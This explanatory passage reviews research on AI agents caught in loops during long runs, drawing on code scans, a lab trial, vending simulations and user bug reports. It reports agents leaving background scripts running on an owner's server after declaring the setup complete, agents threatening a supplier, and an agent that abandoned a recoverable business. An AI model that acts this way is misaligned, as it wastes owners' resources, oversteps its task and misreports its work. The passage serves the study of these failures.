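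On the harder AppWorld tasks, the method doubled the tokens per task but more than tripled the success rate, so each solved task needed fewer tokens. On ScienceWorld, a text game about school science experiments, success rose from 33% to 47%, but each solved task needed 71% more tokens.

Reflection can itself become repetitive. A model trained on text full of second thoughts may keep reconsidering a finished answer, and an agent that writes much the same lesson after each failure has stopped learning from its trials. Harnesses can check for repeated lessons the same way they check for repeated actions, such as by comparing each lesson with the previous ones. When a lesson adds nothing new, retrying without it uses fewer tokens and gives the agent a chance to take a different path.

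## Loops in deployed systems and very long runs

Researchers limit most tests of agents to a few dozen or a few hundred steps. Deployed agents sometimes have no such limit and can run for days while nobody watches. Evidence about them comes from program code, a two-week laboratory trial, simulated and real shops, a video game and user complaints. These sources reveal consequences that short tests can't, but few of them include a count of the runs that went well.

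### Unbounded loops in published code

Hou and colleagues scanned the code of 6,549 agent projects on GitHub for loops that could keep calling a model or tool with nothing certain to stop them. Their program, IAL-Scan, which reads code without running it, found 340 candidates. GPT-5.5 discarded those that looked harmless, leaving 74. Two of the researchers checked these by hand and confirmed 68, in 47 projects.

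One of the 68 is in a project called Bisheng, in the code that connects it to models from the company Moonshot. The code works in four steps:

1. The program sends the message history to the model.
2. The model returns its output with a label that gives the reason it stopped writing. One possible reason is that it wants to use a tool.
3. If the model has requested a web search, the program adds the request and a reply to the history.
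4. If the label is missing or indicates a tool request, the program goes back to step 1.

The loop therefore continues as long as the model requests tools. The model usually stops and answers, but the program has no maximum number of rounds or timeout to end the loop if it doesn't.

Each round also takes more computation than the last, because the program sends the whole history again. If the history starts with s tokens and each round adds g, the model reads a total of

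ns + g × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens in n calls. With 2,000 tokens at the start and 1,000 more per round, ten calls read 65,000 tokens and a hundred calls read 5.15 million. Ten times as many calls use about 79 times as many tokens. A loop like this can't literally run forever, since the history eventually exceeds what the model can read, but by then it may have used a large part of someone's budget.

### Limits that don't cover the loop

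The Bisheng code has a break command, but it exits only the inner loop, which goes through the tools the model has just requested. If the model requests any tool other than web search, the program leaves the inner loop without adding anything to the history. The outer loop then sends the model the same text again, and under greedy decoding the model would make the same request.

A step limit can miss a loop in the same way. Suppose an agent may take up to ten turns to write each draft of a report, and a second agent reviews the draft and sends it back if it isn't good enough. If the reviewer rejects 50 drafts, the writer can take 500 turns without exceeding its limit of ten per draft. The system also has to limit the number of reviews.

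Retries after an error were the most common pattern, with 17 of the 68 cases. The LiteRAG project asks a model for a plan until it gets one that it can read and accept. It ignores errors in reading the plan and asks again, so a model that keeps producing a badly formatted plan keeps the program running. An assistant published by NVIDIA responds to an empty answer by adding "Respond with a real output" to the history and calling the model again, with no limit on retries. The code in both cases is reasonable if the model behaves as the programmer expected. The program fails to stop only when the model keeps repeating an error and the code allows unlimited retries.

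Some limits are also hard to see. Six of the 74 reported loops turned out to be safe, for instance because the framework by default stopped the agent after three iterations.

### What the count of 68 can't show

The 47 affected projects are 0.7% of those scanned, but this isn't the share of agents that get stuck in loops. Hou and colleagues didn't run the agents, so the 68 cases are places where a loop could continue without limit, though in some projects that may never have happened.

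The scan also missed some unbounded loops. The researchers confirmed seven more after checking reports from two simpler methods. When they repeated the scan, GPT-5.5 wrongly discarded four of the 68 confirmed cases in one run and eight in another. The program covers only Python code built with eight frameworks. It also doesn't detect agents that make no progress within a proper limit, and nearly every loop seen in benchmarks is of this kind. The 0.7% figure therefore probably understates how much code lacks an effective limit, and it doesn't measure how often agents loop in use.

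### Agents left running in a laboratory

In *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026), twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make a group of running agents fail. The agents had email accounts, files, access to the chat service Discord and permission to run any command on their own virtual machines. In one case study, a researcher who didn't own the agents tried four times to draw two of them, Ash and Flux, into a loop. Both used the model Kimi K2.5.

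| Request | Result |
|---|---|
| Check for changed files until nothing changes | Ash stopped properly after about three minutes |
| Write the time of each check into a file and monitor that file | Ash started two background scripts with no end condition |
| Compare notes with the other agent | Flux mistook its own messages for another agent's, but resolved this after about six minutes |
| Reply to each of the other agent's messages with a follow-up question | The conversation lasted at least nine days |

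How long a loop lasts is a poor guide to how much it costs. The nine-day conversation used about 60,000 tokens, which would cost less than four cents at $0.60 per million generated tokens, the price Xie and colleagues used in their work on over-searching. The agents' repeated reading of earlier messages could add to that.

It is also debatable whether this was a loop in the sense of repetition without progress. The agents were instructed to keep replying, and they went on to design a coordination protocol that nobody had asked for, so their messages were not simply repeats. The clearer fault is that the instructions had no end condition and neither agent added one.

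The background scripts are more worrying. Ash reported that the setup was complete and moved on, while the scripts kept running on the owner's server. Flux likewise scheduled a job to check for new messages indefinitely. A step limit would not have helped, because it ends the agent's run but not the programs the agent has started. When the researcher asked what would happen with ten such files, Ash correctly predicted that this would waste resources and leave processes that would be hard to stop later. It still left the existing scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

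The case study began with a false alarm. Two agents had been answering each other at length, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. It later turned out that a person had been prompting them every few messages.

Shapira and colleagues also note that hostile text can induce loops. They aimed to show that such failures are possible, so one success in four attempts isn't an estimate of how often they occur.

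### Two thousand messages in a simulated shop

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) does report the number of runs. Agents operated a simulated vending machine, ordering products by email, stocking the machine and setting prices. Each agent began with $500 and paid a $2 daily fee. A run lasted up to 2,000 messages, which usually took five to ten hours and about 25 million tokens, over 400 times as many as the nine-day conversation used. In a later talk about the benchmark, Petersson (2026) compared its 2,000 turns with 175 or fewer in the other benchmarks he listed.

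Every model had five runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, with an average final worth of $2,218, compared with $844 for the one person who tried the task. But it increased its worth in only three of its five runs, and every model had runs that went badly wrong. In four of the published examples, the agents got stuck as follows:

| Model | What it repeated | How long | Recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Statements that the business no longer existed | Nearly 700 messages | No |
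| o3-mini | "Advancing the simulation to the next day", without calling the tool | About 1,300 messages | No |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Daily emails demanding a refund | To the end of the run | No |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | Statements that the business had failed, among other unhelpful replies | Over 800 messages | Yes |

Most failures began when the agent tried to stock the machine before the products had arrived. A supplier's email gave an expected delivery date, and the agent tried to stock the machine that morning and got an error. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem, but the agent concluded that something serious had gone wrong. This fits the finding by Rahman and colleagues that repeated actions often follow from an earlier false assumption.

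Claude 3.5 Sonnet's worst run shows how the harness can sustain a loop. After the failed delivery, the agent announced that it was closing the business. When it noticed that the $2 fee was still leaving its account, it wrote an email to the FBI reporting this as a cybercrime. Soon afterwards, it said it was giving its final response. But the agent had no action for ending the run, and the harness replied to any message without a tool call with an instruction to continue its mission. The agent kept repeating, in different words, that there was no business to run, and eventually sent an empty message.

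This was both premature stopping and a loop. The agent gave up while the business was still recoverable, and the harness then kept prompting it to continue. The harness could have ended the run or notified the agent that its order had arrived. The business lost $24 by the agent's count, which is probably less than the computation cost. The agent put its remaining funds at $476, which is also the lowest final worth of any Sonnet run.

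Haiku's order had arrived too, but the agent had checked its stock only once, before the delivery. It threatened the supplier with legal action, at first with 30 days' notice and eventually with one second's. Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered from a similar situation after it reread an old email and noticed that the products had arrived after it tried to stock them. Gemini had the same evidence throughout, so its recovery seems to have depended on happening to look again.

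*Beyond pass@1* (2026) calls such episodes "meltdowns", in which an agent goes from coherent but wrong to looping, contradicting itself and inventing tool results. It proposes detecting them from the entropy of the agent's recent tool calls. To catch the o3-mini run, a monitor would also have to detect that the tool calls had stopped.

### Whether a long history was the cause

In Vending-Bench, the model saw only the last 30,000 tokens of its history, plus any notes it looked up. Backlund and Petersson tested whether agents failed because this window had filled up. Across nine models, the day sales stopped was barely correlated with the day the window filled (r = 0.17). Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window filled, while two models stopped selling before theirs was full.

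The amount of history a model sees may still matter. GPT-4o mini did worse when it could see 60,000 tokens than when it could see 10,000. Problems that appear only with much longer histories also wouldn't show up with the history capped at 30,000 tokens.

*Gemini 2.5* (2025), Google's technical report on the Gemini 2.5 models, describes an agent that finished *Pokémon Blue* twice, first in 813 hours (about 34 days) and then in 406.5 hours. As its history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, the agent tended to repeat earlier actions instead of forming new plans, though the report calls this observation anecdotal.

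Its harness had features that could help with this. According to the description quoted in *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (2026), the harness replaced the record of actions with a summary every 100 turns and compressed the summaries again every 1,000. Every 25 turns, a second copy of the model read the same history and criticised the first copy's play. The developer changed the harness during the first run, so the second run's shorter length can't be credited to any one feature.

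Summaries made Qwen3-8B loop more often on short tasks, but they may help in a game that lasts hundreds of hours, where the full record would contain many old actions for the model to copy.

### Conversations between agents in a real shop

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) moved the vending business into the company's offices. A Claude agent named Claudius ran the shop, and another, named Seymour Cash, acted as its chief executive. Staff sometimes woke up to find the two had been chatting all night, drifting from sales to "eternal transcendence".

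In the published excerpt, both agents keep announcing the end of the conversation, but each announcement prompts another reply. Each agent declares an ultimate and final success, and the other answers with its own ultimate and final confirmation. One agent gives the duration as 12 hours and 47 minutes, but this may not be the true length of the exchange, because in the same message the agent also claims an infinite list of future sales on four continents.

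The pattern probably comes from the models more than from the shop. Anthropic links it to a "spiritual bliss" state described in the system card published with Claude 4. In Asterisk's *Claude Finds God*, a researcher recalls letting copies of Claude talk freely to one another. Nearly every conversation turned to consciousness, then to gratitude and finally to something like bliss. The shop agents' conversations ended in much the same way, even though the agents had sales targets.

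Andon Labs, which built the shop's software, describes a related problem in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025). A chief executive agent was waiting for staff to handle refunds, which it couldn't do itself. After more than half an hour without a reply, it was describing the delay as a nuclear apocalypse, and it also created many practically meaningless notes and tasks in the same apocalyptic terms. Andon Labs found that agents' language escalates over time as they talk to themselves and each other, and that in extreme cases they stop using their tools efficiently. This may not be independent evidence, since the business has the same name in both reports and the agents could be the same.

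Anthropic eventually stopped the all-night conversations with what it calls "more aggressive prompting". It doesn't report a comparison with and without this prompting, and it also changed the models, tools and procedures over the same period.

Newer models manage a simulated business for much longer. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a harder version that lasts a simulated year and adds problems such as dishonest suppliers. In a competition between three agents, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, according to Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026). An agent that often stalled in the first few weeks could hardly reach that average, but one that occasionally looped or wasted long periods still could.

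### Loops reported by developers and users

Bug reports come from people whose agents failed. Rehman, Kashif and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, examined 944 resolved or closed bug reports from 21 projects. The paper has separate categories for endless loops, runs that continue after they should have stopped, and runs that stop too early. In one report, several agents repeated their tasks, and the agent that was supposed to combine their results never ran. In another, a chain of agents stopped after the first agent.

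These three categories belong to a larger group, problems with coordinating and executing agents, which makes up 22% of the reports. Two other categories account for about half of that group, so loops and errors in stopping can make up at most about 11% of all reports. Many of these faults were in the software that passes work between agents, so a better model wouldn't necessarily fix them.

Users of commercial agents describe similar failures. In *Infinite loop bug while using the Gemini 3*, a thread on Google's developer forum, one person asks whether a loop will use up their quota. Someone replies that the agent can get stuck when it meets an unexpected error and "tries too hard to fix it autonomously". They recommend stopping the agent immediately, then telling it to attempt the fix once and report the error if that fails. Another user answers that their own request had been very clear.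 In *[Bug] Gemini 3 Pro*, a user who tests many models for business use complains that Gemini 3 Pro is the worst of the leading models for looping and "burning through tokens".

User complaints about loops confirm that they waste tokens people have paid for, but can't be used to estimate how often loops happen, because users whose agents finish normally have little reason to post. Complaints also overrepresent failures that are easy to see, since a user will notice an agent that repeats itself for an hour but may never learn that another agent stopped one search too soon. To estimate how often either happens, a provider would have to sample from all its runs, including those nobody complained about.
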